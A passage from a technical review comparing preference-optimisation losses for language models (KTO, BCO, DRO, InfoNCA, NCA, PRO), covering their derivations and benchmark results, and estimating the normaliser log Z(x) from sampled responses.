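The experiments show that KTO can behave as if it had no offset. During training of Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, z0 fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO and plain cross-entropy (BCO with delta at zero) both ended close to the reference model, while BCO and DPO moved further away. Response lengths followed the same pattern. A smaller Llama model trained on Capybara averaged 323 tokens per response after KTO and 324 after plain cross-entropy, compared with 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO.

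But these models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the estimate to approach zero in that case. The comparison between BCO and plain cross-entropy isolates the offset and favours the midpoint. No run combined the midpoint with KTO's loss, so the results don't show how much of the gap between KTO and BCO comes from z0.

### How BCO performs

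The main experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of pairs, UltraFeedback and Capybara, plain cross-entropy beat supervised fine-tuning but fell short of DPO. KTO also fell short of DPO in most cases. With the midpoint added, BCO roughly matched DPO, and where BCO scored higher on UltraFeedback, the difference was not statistically significant.

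The researchers then used HelpSteer2, a dataset with five-point helpfulness ratings whose prompts come mostly from conversations shared by real users. They labelled responses with the top rating of 4 as good and those rated 0 to 3 as bad, which made 38.65% of the 14,442 labels good. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt and left out ties. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat it only on the two small ones. The labels kept some information that the pairs discarded. For example, DPO treats a response rated 2 as the winner if the other got a 1, while BCO and KTO treat it as bad. This may explain part of BCO's lead over DPO, but not its lead over KTO, which used the same labels.

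They also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and ran standard chat tests. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The other two columns are win rates, and the one for AlpacaEval 2 is adjusted for length.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 8.28 | 20.9% | 26.9% |
| After DPO | 8.17 | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| After KTO | 8.24 | 23.4% | 27.8% |
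| After BCO | 8.32 | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 8.43 | 31.4% | 47.7% |
| After DPO | 8.40 | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| After KTO | 8.30 | 28.3% | 47.8% |
| After BCO | 8.59 | 30.5% | 50.6% |

BCO beat KTO in all six comparisons and DPO in five. The Arena-Hard scores have error margins of about 2 points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there is uncertain. On Qwen, all three methods lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score.

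The HelpSteer2 comparison with KTO is in doubt because it may have increased the weight on the wrong labels. The paper reports setting lambda_U, KTO's weight on bad responses, to 1.58 to correct for the shortage of good labels. Bad labels were already more common, so this would give them about 2.5 times the total weight of good ones, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good labels at least as much total weight as bad ones. Lambda_U may be a misprint for lambda_D, the weight on good responses, but if it isn't, the experiment put KTO at a disadvantage. BCO's lead over KTO on the datasets of pairs doesn't depend on this setting.

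### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

BCO's proof compares good and bad responses to the same prompts, but users' good and bad labels often come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose a model answers the easy and hard prompts equally often and users label every response correctly. The easy prompt would supply 83% of the good labels, and the hard prompt 64% of the bad ones. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up would be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts. A classifier could then separate the labels partly by topic, without learning what makes a response good.

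The 2024 version of the BCO paper corrects for this by reweighting the bad examples so that their prompts have the same distribution as those of the good examples:

> weight of a bad response to prompt x = P(x | good label) / P(x | bad label)

This is called a density ratio. To estimate it, developers turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and train a small classifier to predict whether the prompt came from the good or the bad set. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier assigns probability q to "good", the ratio is q/(1 − q). In the example, bad responses get a weight of 0.833/0.357 = 2.33 on the easy prompt and 0.167/0.643 = 0.26 on the hard one. After weighting, the easy prompt accounts for 83% of both groups.

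The 2025 version leaves the weights out, but Hugging Face still offers them as an option in its experimental BCO software. By default, the software trains the small classifier on 1,024 prompts and keeps the weights between 0.5 and 10 so that a few examples don't dominate. In the example, the lower limit would raise the hard prompt's weight from 0.26 to 0.5, giving that prompt 28% of the total weight on bad responses instead of the intended 17%.

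A drawback of the correction is that it gives the least weight to failures on the prompts where the model fails most. It also can't make up for missing data. If users never criticise a response to a writing prompt, the dataset has no writing examples labelled bad to reweight.

### An offset of zero

The simplest replacement for z0 is zero. Hugging Face's KTO software offers this as an unpaired version of APO-zero, a loss that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed for pairs:

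> APO-zero loss = −σ( implied reward of the winner ) + σ( implied reward of the loser )

Since σ(−u) equals 1 − σ(u), this loss equals KTO's on the same two responses, apart from a constant, when z0 is 0 and both lambdas are 1. KTO's ablation with z0 = 0 therefore also tests the unpaired version. The ablation slightly lowered the average score, but fixing z0 at 0 removes the extra forward pass and lets developers train with one example per device.

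D'Oosterlinck and colleagues were mainly concerned with a problem that no offset in KTO's loss can solve. Suppose the winners in a dataset would score about 8 out of 10 and the losers 6, but the model being trained already scores 9. Making the winners more likely could then make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, they found that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they planned to train, had written about 80% of the winning responses. For such data they propose another loss, APO-down, which makes both the winner and the loser less likely while widening the gap between them.

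A good label carries the same risk, because a response can pass the judge's threshold and still be worse than what the policy usually writes. Hugging Face therefore recommends the unpaired APO loss when the good responses are better than the model's default output. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared their two APO losses with DPO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning on four datasets, and one of the APO losses performed best on each. This supports matching the loss to the data, though testing two losses also gave APO an extra chance of the best result.

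### A threshold that sets the labels

If the feedback consists of scores, developers can choose where "good" begins. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, start from the fact that the optimal policy makes a response more common only if its reward exceeds beta × log Z(x). They replace this unknown threshold with one percentile of all the scores in the dataset, usually the median. Images that score at or above it count as good and the rest as bad. Training then uses cross-entropy with no offset in the logit, and weights each example by

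> 1 + c × |score − threshold|

With the default c of 5, an image at the threshold has a weight of 1, and one that scores 0.2 above or below it has a weight of 2.

An approximation error is riskier here than in KTO or BCO, because a wrong threshold can reverse the direction of a step, while a wrong offset in their losses changes its size. In the running example, the ideal thresholds are 0.93 for the easy prompt and 0.77 for the hard one, so any single threshold mislabels a response with a reward of 0.8 on one of them. The weighting limits the effect of such errors for scores close to the threshold.

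Bai and colleagues prove that, with more data, training converges on the minimum of their own loss. They also state that the error relative to the ideal rule vanishes as the estimate of the score distribution improves, but more scores can't remove the part of the error that comes from differences between prompts. They acknowledge that a global threshold may work poorly when scores vary greatly between prompts and suggest thresholds that depend on the prompt.

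The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored slightly higher when trained with the method than with a version of KTO for image models. The method led on all 15 combinations of three prompt sets and five reward models. On one prompt set, the ImageReward scores were 0.760 with the method and 0.737 with the KTO version. The two methods differ in their loss and weighting as well as their threshold, and people didn't judge the images.

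The choice of percentile mattered more. On the same prompts, ImageReward scores were 0.711 with the threshold at the 30th percentile, 0.751 at the median and 0.517 at the 70th percentile, where few good examples remain. The actual thresholds may not match these percentiles, because the paper reports that the median cut labelled 26% of the training images as good, and a true median would label at least half.

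### When the bad examples aren't really bad

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* applies binary losses to data with no judgements. To teach a model one person's writing style, it treats that person's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. But other people's texts are often good too, and they share grammar, subject knowledge and common habits with the target user's, so training against them can make the model worse at the task itself.

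The paper's method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on positive examples and a mixture of unknown ones. Suppose a share alpha of other people's texts would also suit the target user. The average loss from treating all of them as bad is then

> alpha × (average loss on the suitable texts) + (1 − alpha) × (average loss on the unsuitable texts)

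Nobody knows which of other people's texts suit the target user, but the user's own texts can stand in for the suitable ones. C-BPO starts with the average loss from treating other people's texts as bad. It subtracts alpha, the share of those texts that are suitable, times the average loss from treating the user's own texts as bad, then divides the result by 1 − alpha. If alpha is 0.4 and the average loss is 0.60 on other people's texts and 0.90 on the user's own, the corrected loss is (0.60 − 0.36)/0.6 = 0.40. C-BPO replaces negative results with zero, since a flexible model could otherwise keep lowering the loss by overfitting.

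To estimate alpha, C-BPO trains a small classifier to recognise the user's texts from their embeddings. It then divides the classifier's average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts by the user. If these averages were 0.3 and 0.75, alpha would be 0.4.

C-BPO keeps BCO's midpoint but tracks the average rewards of the two groups separately. The C-BPO paper describes ordinary BCO as averaging all the rewards in a batch, which would pull the offset towards the larger group. BCO's published formula avoids this problem by giving each group's mean equal weight, but software that takes a plain batch average would still have it.

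The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on five writing tasks. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task | Imitating the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
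| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

BCO beat KTO on every task, by 0.003 to 0.017, but both did worse than imitating the user's texts. C-BPO beat BCO by 0.018 to 0.038. These runs used equal numbers of texts from the user and from other people, so tracking the two averages separately should have made little difference. Most of the gain therefore probably came from correcting the labels. The separate averages mattered more when the groups were unequal. With 1.5 times as many texts from other people as from the user, and only a short history for the user, C-BPO without separate averages also did worse than imitation.

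## How can a method learn from scores instead of labels?

A binary method uses only whether a score is above or below a threshold. Several other methods also use the size of the score. Direct reward optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to learn the normalising term. InfoNCA and NCA compare several scored responses to the same prompt, and proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) puts pairs, labels and scores into one loss.

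### Weighting KTO by score

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the simplest way to use scores in KTO is to label responses good above a threshold and bad below it, and to give more weight to scores of high magnitude. If the threshold is 5 on a ten-point scale and the weight is the distance from it, a response that scores 9 has four times the weight of one that scores 6.

The weight affects how fast a response's probability rises, but KTO still has no target log-ratio. So with enough training, responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 could both end up with log-ratios far above z0, whereas under the optimal policy their log-ratios would be 3 nats apart when beta is 0.1. Weighting also doesn't correct a misplaced threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave losses designed for scores to future work.

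### DRO learns the normaliser with a second network

DRO starts from the equation that holds for the optimal policy, in which the reward equals the implied reward plus beta × log Z(x). It replaces the unknown last term with V(x), the output of a second network that sees only the prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, which writes tau for beta, trains both networks to minimise

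> DRO loss = ½ × the average, over scored responses, of ( r(x, y) − V(x) − beta × log-ratio(y) )²

A squared error can't be negative, so the loss is lowest when every bracket is zero. In that case

> π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / exp(V(x)/beta)

The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which is only possible if exp(V(x)/beta) equals Z(x). V(x) therefore equals beta × log Z(x) at the joint optimum, even though the method never computes the sum. The two networks can train together without an extra constraint to keep them consistent.

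The proof that this optimum is unique assumes that the data cover every response the reference model could give. Real datasets cover only a small fraction of them. With one response per prompt, a value network could bring the loss to zero by memorising each prompt's score, which would leave the policy identical to the reference model. DRO works on such data only if the value network generalises from similar prompts.

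Let e be the quantity in the bracket. One training step then changes the networks in these directions:

> policy: + beta × e × ∇ log π(y|x)
>
> value network: + e × ∇ V(x)

In practice, the researchers divide the policy's step by beta, which they found works better. If a response's reward is higher than V(x) plus its implied reward, both the response's probability and V(x) go up. The policy's step shrinks to zero as the log-ratio approaches (r − V)/beta, and reverses if the log-ratio passes that value.

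For any fixed policy, the best value of V for a prompt is the average of r − beta × log-ratio over the responses in the data. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so the best value is the average score. If the reference model produced the data in the running example, V would start near 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one. As training makes bad responses rarer, the average log-ratio falls, eventually to −4.31 on the easy prompt and −6.70 on the hard one. The best values of V rise to 0.93 and 0.77, which equal beta × log Z(x) for the two prompts.

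### What an error in V does to the policy

The value network will never be exactly right. Suppose training holds V fixed at some imperfect estimate and finds the best policy for it, π_V. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the data and V_best the best value for π_V. Then, for every response,

> | log( π_V(y|x) / π_opt(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/beta) × the maximum, over responses, of | ( V_best(x) − V(x) ) × ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

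If V is right, the policy is optimal. For the same error in V, halving beta doubles the bound. The bound also grows when the policy gives some response much more probability than it had in the data.

In the running example, suppose V is 0.85 for both prompts, halfway between the correct values, and the data contain every response in the reference model's proportions. The best policy then succeeds 99.99% of the time on the easy prompt and 99.98% on the hard one, so the error in V barely matters. Bad responses are about 2.2 times as common as they should be on the easy prompt and less than half as common as they should be on the hard one, but they are very rare on both. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, good responses still receive almost all of the probability.

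That protection depends on the data covering every response. When the data has only a few responses per prompt, probability can move to and from responses outside the training data. This is how a shared offset could leave the hard prompt's success rate at 45% in the earlier regression example. The bound is a reason to want an accurate V, but it is little help in predicting how a policy trained on a sparse dataset will behave.

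### Why V is more than a baseline

Reinforcement learning methods often subtract an estimate of the average reward, called a baseline, from each reward to make training less noisy. When the policy generates its own training responses, any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average step unchanged. This is because the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over those responses is zero, since raising some probabilities means lowering others by the same total.

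DRO learns from a fixed dataset, whose responses usually come from other models, so this average isn't zero. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the policy and the reference model both give each a probability of 50%. The policy is already optimal. Suppose also that 80% of the examples are A. If V is correct, every error is zero and the policy doesn't change. But if V is 0.1 too low, every example looks 0.1 better than expected. Training then pushes up both responses, A four times as often as B, and the policy drifts towards A only because the data contain more of it. If V is too high, the policy drifts away from A.

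The effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model also depends on where the responses come from. DRO penalises the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Half the average of this square has the same gradient as the KL divergence when the policy generates the responses, but generally not when they come from a dataset.

### DRO's results against KTO

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of T5, a family of Google models from 2020. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, rescaled its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

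| | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRO beat the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beat the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO beat KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO's lead over KTO is much larger than the standard deviations of about 1 percentage point, but it is smaller on the larger model. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* acknowledges that its tests were limited in scale and number of tasks, and even the larger model is small by current standards.

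The way the researchers turned scores into labels for KTO probably added to DRO's lead. They labelled a response good if its score was above the average for its batch of 32 examples, and bad otherwise. With scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the average of a random batch would typically differ from the dataset's average by about 0.18. A response scoring 0.1 above the dataset's average would therefore get a bad label in almost 30% of batches. The researchers also didn't weight KTO's examples by score. The comparison suggests that someone with scores would get better results from DRO than from turning the scores into labels this way for KTO, but not that DRO would beat KTO on labels people gave directly.

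Tuning may also matter. The researchers tried three values of beta for each method on the smaller model. KTO did best at 5.0, the highest, and DRO did best at its default of 1.0. At 5.0, an example loses half its weight only 0.35 nats from z0, so the best KTO run was the one whose examples stopped influencing the policy soonest. A higher beta or a lower learning rate might have improved KTO.

PaLM 2's verdicts may also partly reflect length. The paper attributes DRO's wins to a mixture of helpfulness and concision, yet DRO's response is longer in most of the sample pairs the paper prints. In one example, the models were asked only whether a book review was good or bad, and KTO's model answered in two words while DRO's wrote a paragraph.

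### What "multiple values" means

The experiment that compared single and multiple values also tested whether DRO needs separate networks. The table shows how often each version beat the starting model.

| | Single value per batch | Multiple values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy and value share a network | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |

Separating the networks made the largest difference, and using multiple values helped only when the networks were separate. These runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of the usual 40,000, so they might not show how the versions compare after full training.

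The paper describes the multiple values in two ways. Its description of the implementation contrasts a single value per batch with a value per token, while an appendix asks whether V depends on the "state", which for this loss means the prompt. The theory calls for a value for each prompt, whereas a value for each token could also depend on the part of the response written so far. The 4.5-point gain supports using something more flexible than one value per batch, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from giving each prompt its own normaliser.

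UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt. DRO treats them as separate examples, but the value network can still learn from all four scores. The experiments therefore don't test DRO on the kind of data the paper proposes it for, where each prompt has one response. A simpler version that drops the value network and uses the variance within a batch was less competitive.

### InfoNCA generalises DPO to several scores

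When a prompt has several scored responses, a method can compare them directly without learning V. The usual approach turns two of the responses into a pair for DPO and leaves out the rest. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes two losses that use all the scores.

InfoNCA comes from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the optimal policy and K − 1 responses from the reference model, shuffles them, and reveals their scores. The chance that response i came from the optimal policy is

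> w_i = exp(r_i/T) / ( exp(r_1/T) + ... + exp(r_K/T) )

Here T is a temperature that sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. (Chen and colleagues write alpha.) The normaliser doesn't appear, because all K responses share a prompt and Z(x) cancels. InfoNCA trains the policy to make the same guesses from its implied rewards, R_i:

> InfoNCA loss = − the sum, over i, of w_i × log( exp(R_i) / ( exp(R_1) + ... + exp(R_K) ) )

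This is the cross-entropy loss for a classifier with K categories, except that the target is a set of probabilities over the categories instead of a single category. DPO is the special case with two responses and a temperature approaching zero. All the weight then goes to the response with the higher score, and the loss becomes −log σ(R_w − R_l).

InfoNCA also shares DPO's weakness. Adding the same number to every implied reward changes nothing, so all K responses can become less likely together.

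### NCA fixes the level as well

NCA changes the game so that it involves one response at a time. The response comes either from the optimal policy or from the reference model, with equal chances, and the classifier has to guess which. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is σ(log-ratio), where the log-ratio compares the optimal policy with the reference model. This depends on the level of the log-ratio and not only on how it compares with the others. The loss is

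> NCA loss = − the sum, over i, of [ w_i × log σ(R_i) + (1/K) × log σ(−R_i) ]

The first part pushes each implied reward up, with more force for higher scores, and the second pushes all of them down equally. The two forces balance when R_i equals log(K × w_i), which is the same as

> R_i = r_i/T − log( the average of exp(r_j/T) over the K responses )

The last term is an estimate of log Z(x) from the responses at hand. The table works through four responses with T at 1.

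| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, w | 0.657 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.012 |
| Implied reward at NCA's minimum | +0.97 | −0.03 | −1.03 | −3.03 |
| Implied reward 2 lower throughout | −1.03 | −2.03 | −3.03 | −5.03 |

InfoNCA treats the last two rows as equally good. Under NCA, the last row would push all four responses upwards, the best one most strongly. At the start of training, when every implied reward is zero, the two losses push in the same directions, so the difference appears only as the policy moves.

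NCA sets the absolute level of probability, but it uses only the differences between scores. If all four scores rose or fell by 3 points, the weights would stay the same. If all four responses to a prompt were poor, training would still make the best of them more likely, even if the reference model could often do better.

The theory behind NCA also assumes that beta is 1, so the implied reward is the log-ratio itself, but Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by beta, as DPO does. If beta is below 1, meeting the targets for all possible responses would generally require probabilities that add up to more than one, so no policy could meet them all. InfoNCA doesn't have this problem because its targets can shift. With beta below 1, NCA can still keep good responses from becoming less likely, but its guarantee of reaching the optimal policy no longer holds exactly.

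### How InfoNCA and NCA perform

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. Their own methods used all four scored responses for each prompt. They compared the results with DPO trained on one pair per prompt, on three pairs (the best response against each of the others) and on all six pairs. The last column shows how often people preferred the model's responses to those of ordinary DPO.

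| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9% | not tested |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA scored best with the automatic judges, but people liked DPO with three pairs about as much as either new method, even though that version of DPO uses only the identity of the best response. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from including more responses rather than from knowing their exact scores. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from two to four, the average of their results for both methods rose from 81.9 to 83.5 on a 100-point scale.

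NCA's advantage is clearer for reasoning tasks. UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, programming and logic, has no scores, so InfoNCA is the same as DPO there. NCA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average test score from 24.5 to 35.7, while DPO raised it only to 25.5. On a larger Mixtral model, NCA raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9 and DPO lowered it to 50.1. As the theory predicts, the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose with NCA. Making preferred responses less likely is especially harmful in reasoning data, where they are often the correct answers.

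Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's preferred responses before the comparison, but not the smaller one. Because NCA makes preferred responses more likely, some of its gain on the smaller model may come from making up for that missing fine-tuning. The gain of 1.6 points on the larger model is probably a better guide to what NCA adds after fine-tuning, though the harm from DPO is large on that model too.

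### PRO splits the DPO loss in two

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call DPO's failure to fix the level of the log-ratios "likelihood underdetermination". They trace it to one part of the DPO loss, which their method, PRO, replaces.

Let u be the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. For a single pair, the DPO loss is exactly equal to

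> −log σ(u) = −u/2 + ½ × ( −log σ(u) − log σ(−u) )

When u is 1, for example, this is 0.313 = −0.5 + 0.813. The first part, which Guo and colleagues call the optimiser, rewards a wider gap at a constant rate. The second part, the regulariser, penalises a gap in either direction and is smallest when u is zero. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of the first part but leaves the second unchanged.

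Since the regulariser doesn't depend on which response won, developers can apply it to responses that nobody has judged. Standard DPO applies it only to the two responses in each recorded pair, so the loss doesn't rise just because both become less likely. If the regulariser also compared them with all other responses, a joint fall would separate them from the rest and raise the loss. Guo and colleagues prove that this comparison determines the probability level of each labelled response. At the optimum, all unseen responses have the same ratio of policy to reference probability, while favoured responses have a higher ratio and disfavoured ones a lower ratio.

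Comparing a response with every other possible response is infeasible, so PRO groups all the unseen ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. In the example from Im and colleagues, where B beats A and C never appears, C is the hyper response. The DPO loss is about the same whether the policy leaves C's probability at 0.30 or raises it to 0.70. PRO penalises the increase because it also compares A and B with C. With beta at 1, the total penalty from those comparisons is 1.45 when C is at 0.30 and 2.10 when it is at 0.70.

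Unlike the responses in the three-response example, a typical full-length response has such a tiny probability that the hyper response has practically all the probability under both models. The hyper response's log-ratio is therefore almost exactly zero, and Guo and colleagues set its implied reward to zero in all their experiments. In practice, then, the regulariser pulls the implied reward of each labelled response back towards zero.

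This also limits the protection. PRO treats all the responses inside the hyper response as one, so the loss doesn't change when probability moves from one unseen response to another. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because the total probability of the unseen responses is fixed and most of them start with extremely low probabilities. But nearly every response a chatbot writes is one that wasn't in its training data, so its style could still change in a harmful way while that total stays fixed.

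### One loss for pairs, labels and scores

The optimiser also has a form that works for other kinds of feedback. Averaged over many pairs, it gives each response a number, s, and becomes

> − beta × the average, over labelled responses, of s(y) × log π(y|x)

For pairs, s is the share of comparisons that the response wins, minus ½, so the winner of a single pair gets +½ and the loser −½. Labels can take the same two values. For scores, s is the response's score minus the average score for the prompt, so responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If a prompt has only one scored response, this difference is zero, and the method would need an average from somewhere else. PRO's use of scores therefore suits datasets with several responses per prompt.

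The full loss adds the regulariser, multiplied by a coefficient, alpha. If alpha is too small, the loss may have no minimum. As a bad response's log-probability falls, the optimiser's part of the loss falls at a constant rate, and the penalty for a very large gap grows at a constant rate. If the first rate is higher, the loss keeps falling. Guo and colleagues prove that a large enough alpha guarantees an optimum. For pairs, one choice of alpha turns PRO into DPO with extra comparisons, in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response.

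### How PRO performs

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With beta at 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training while its win rate fell. PRO's response length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation, whether it was trained on pairs or labels. KTO's responses also more than doubled in length. Its loss doesn't rely on contrasting pairs, so underdetermination can't be the only cause of such growth. KTO did better at other values of beta, and its win rate was clearly higher than DPO's when the researchers tried several values for each method.

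They then unbalanced the labels by removing 99% of the good ones. With the settings that had worked best on the full data, PRO's win rate was 5.57% and KTO's was 22.56%, and both models produced repetitive nonsense. Raising beta didn't fix this. Raising alpha from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted PRO's win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had reached with all the data, but raising alpha further to 25 lowered the win rate to 52.02%. PRO can cope with very few good labels, but only after careful tuning. KTO adjusts for unbalanced labels with its lambdas, and changing beta doesn't test that adjustment.

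The next table gives results for a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. ARC and GPQA contain science questions, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length.

| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
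| DPO, pairs | 18.4 | 5.52 | 61.8 | 19.2 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| KTO, labels | 17.4 | 5.98 | 55.4 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 33.0 |
| NCA, pairs | 17.2 | 6.03 | 58.6 | 26.4 | 42.4 | 32.1 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 61.3 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| PRO, labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 59.8 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| NCA, four scores | – | – | 59.6 | 29.0 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| PRO, two scores | – | – | 59.5 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
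| PRO, four scores | – | – | 59.5 | 29.4 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

Among the methods trained on pairs or labels, one of the two versions of PRO comes first or second on every test. PRO beats DPO by about 10 points on IFEval, but many of the other gaps are small. With two scores per prompt, PRO has the lowest GPQA result in the table. For the comparison of pairs and labels, Guo and colleagues report each method's best result across several values of beta, which favours methods whose results vary more.

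The table also allows a rough comparison of scores with labels, because PRO used both. With two responses per prompt, scores did better than labels on TruthfulQA (45.9 to 42.7) and slightly worse on the other three tests. Adding two more scored responses raised TruthfulQA to 49.5 and GPQA to 32.8, and barely changed the other two. As in the experiment with three DPO pairs, using more responses per prompt seems to have helped at least as much as using exact scores.

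## How well can the normaliser be estimated from several responses to one prompt?

NCA estimates log Z(x) from the scored responses in a dataset, which usually come from other models. Developers who can generate and score new responses can instead estimate it for the reference model itself. This estimate is good when the reference model often succeeds, but it becomes poor as successes get rare. Several recent methods use it, or the simpler average reward, to train strong reasoning models. How well these methods work depends less on an accurate Z(x) than one might expect.

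### Averaging exponentiated rewards

To estimate Z(x), draw G responses to the prompt from the reference model, score them, and average exp(reward/beta):

> Z estimate = (1/G) × ( exp(r_1/beta) + ... + exp(r_G/beta) )

This estimate is unbiased. The expected value of each term is the sum, over all responses y, of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta), which is the definition of Z(x). The average of G terms therefore also has expected value Z(x), even if G is 1.

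Training needs log Z(x), however, and the logarithm of the estimate (the "log-mean-exp" of the rewards) is too low on average. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality

> average of log( Z estimate ) ≤ log( average of Z estimate ) = log Z(x)

For example, if the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2. The average of the two logarithms is 0.55, but log 2 is 0.69. When the noise is small, the shortfall is roughly half the relative variance (the variance of the estimate divided by Z(x) squared).

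### Eight responses to a hard prompt

On the hard prompt in the running example, where the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the true log Z(x) is 7.70 and the optimal log-ratios are +2.30 for good responses and −7.70 for bad ones. The table shows what a developer would get by using the same group of eight responses to estimate log Z(x) and to train the model.

| Good responses in the group | Chance | Estimate of log Z(x) | Target log-ratio, good | Target log-ratio, bad |
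| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43.0% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 38.3% | 7.92 | +2.08 | −7.92 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 8.61 | +1.39 | −8.61 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 9.02 | +0.98 | −9.02 |
| 4 or more | 0.5% | 9.31 or more | +0.69 or less | −9.31 or less |

The average estimate is 4.66, about 3 nats too low. Each group's estimate is either 0, when the group contains no good responses, or slightly too high, so none is close to the average. The small-noise rule predicts a shortfall of only 0.56 here, because it doesn't account for groups with no good responses.

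More responses fix the problem, and so does an easier prompt.

| | Easy prompt, G = 8 | Hard prompt, G = 8 | Hard prompt, G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with no good response | 0.4% | 43% | 0.1% |
| True log Z(x) | 9.31 | 7.70 | 7.70 |
| Average estimate | 9.20 | 4.66 | 7.61 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.71 | 4.06 | 0.50 |

### How the error reaches the policy

In a regression on single rewards, the target log-ratio is r/beta − log Z(x). Underestimating log Z(x) by 3 nats raises the target of every response to that prompt by 3 nats, whatever its reward.

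The damage depends on which responses the policy then trains on. If it trains on the same eight that produced the estimate and none of them is good, every response gets a target of zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Reusing these responses also caps every target at log G, which is 2.08 for a group of eight, because the estimate of Z(x) includes each response's own exp(r/beta)/G.

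If the policy trains on other responses, that ceiling disappears. A good response that appears after an empty group has a target of +10, which would multiply its probability by 22,026. A leave-one-out estimate sets each response's offset using only the other members of its group. If a group contains one good response, the other seven are all bad, so the good one also gets a target of +10.

Drawing a fresh group at every step would average out the noise but not the bias. A squared loss fits the average target, which for good responses to the hard prompt would be 10 − 4.66 = 5.34. That corresponds to a 209-fold increase in probability, but the probability of good responses can rise at most tenfold. Reusing one saved group per prompt throughout training takes less compute, but the target then has the same error every time that prompt is used.

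### How many samples are enough?

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, the variance of a single exp(r/beta) is p × (1 − p) × (exp(1/beta) − 1)². Dividing by Z(x) squared gives the relative variance. When beta is small enough for the good responses to dominate Z(x), this simplifies to

> relative variance of one sample ≈ (1 − p)/p

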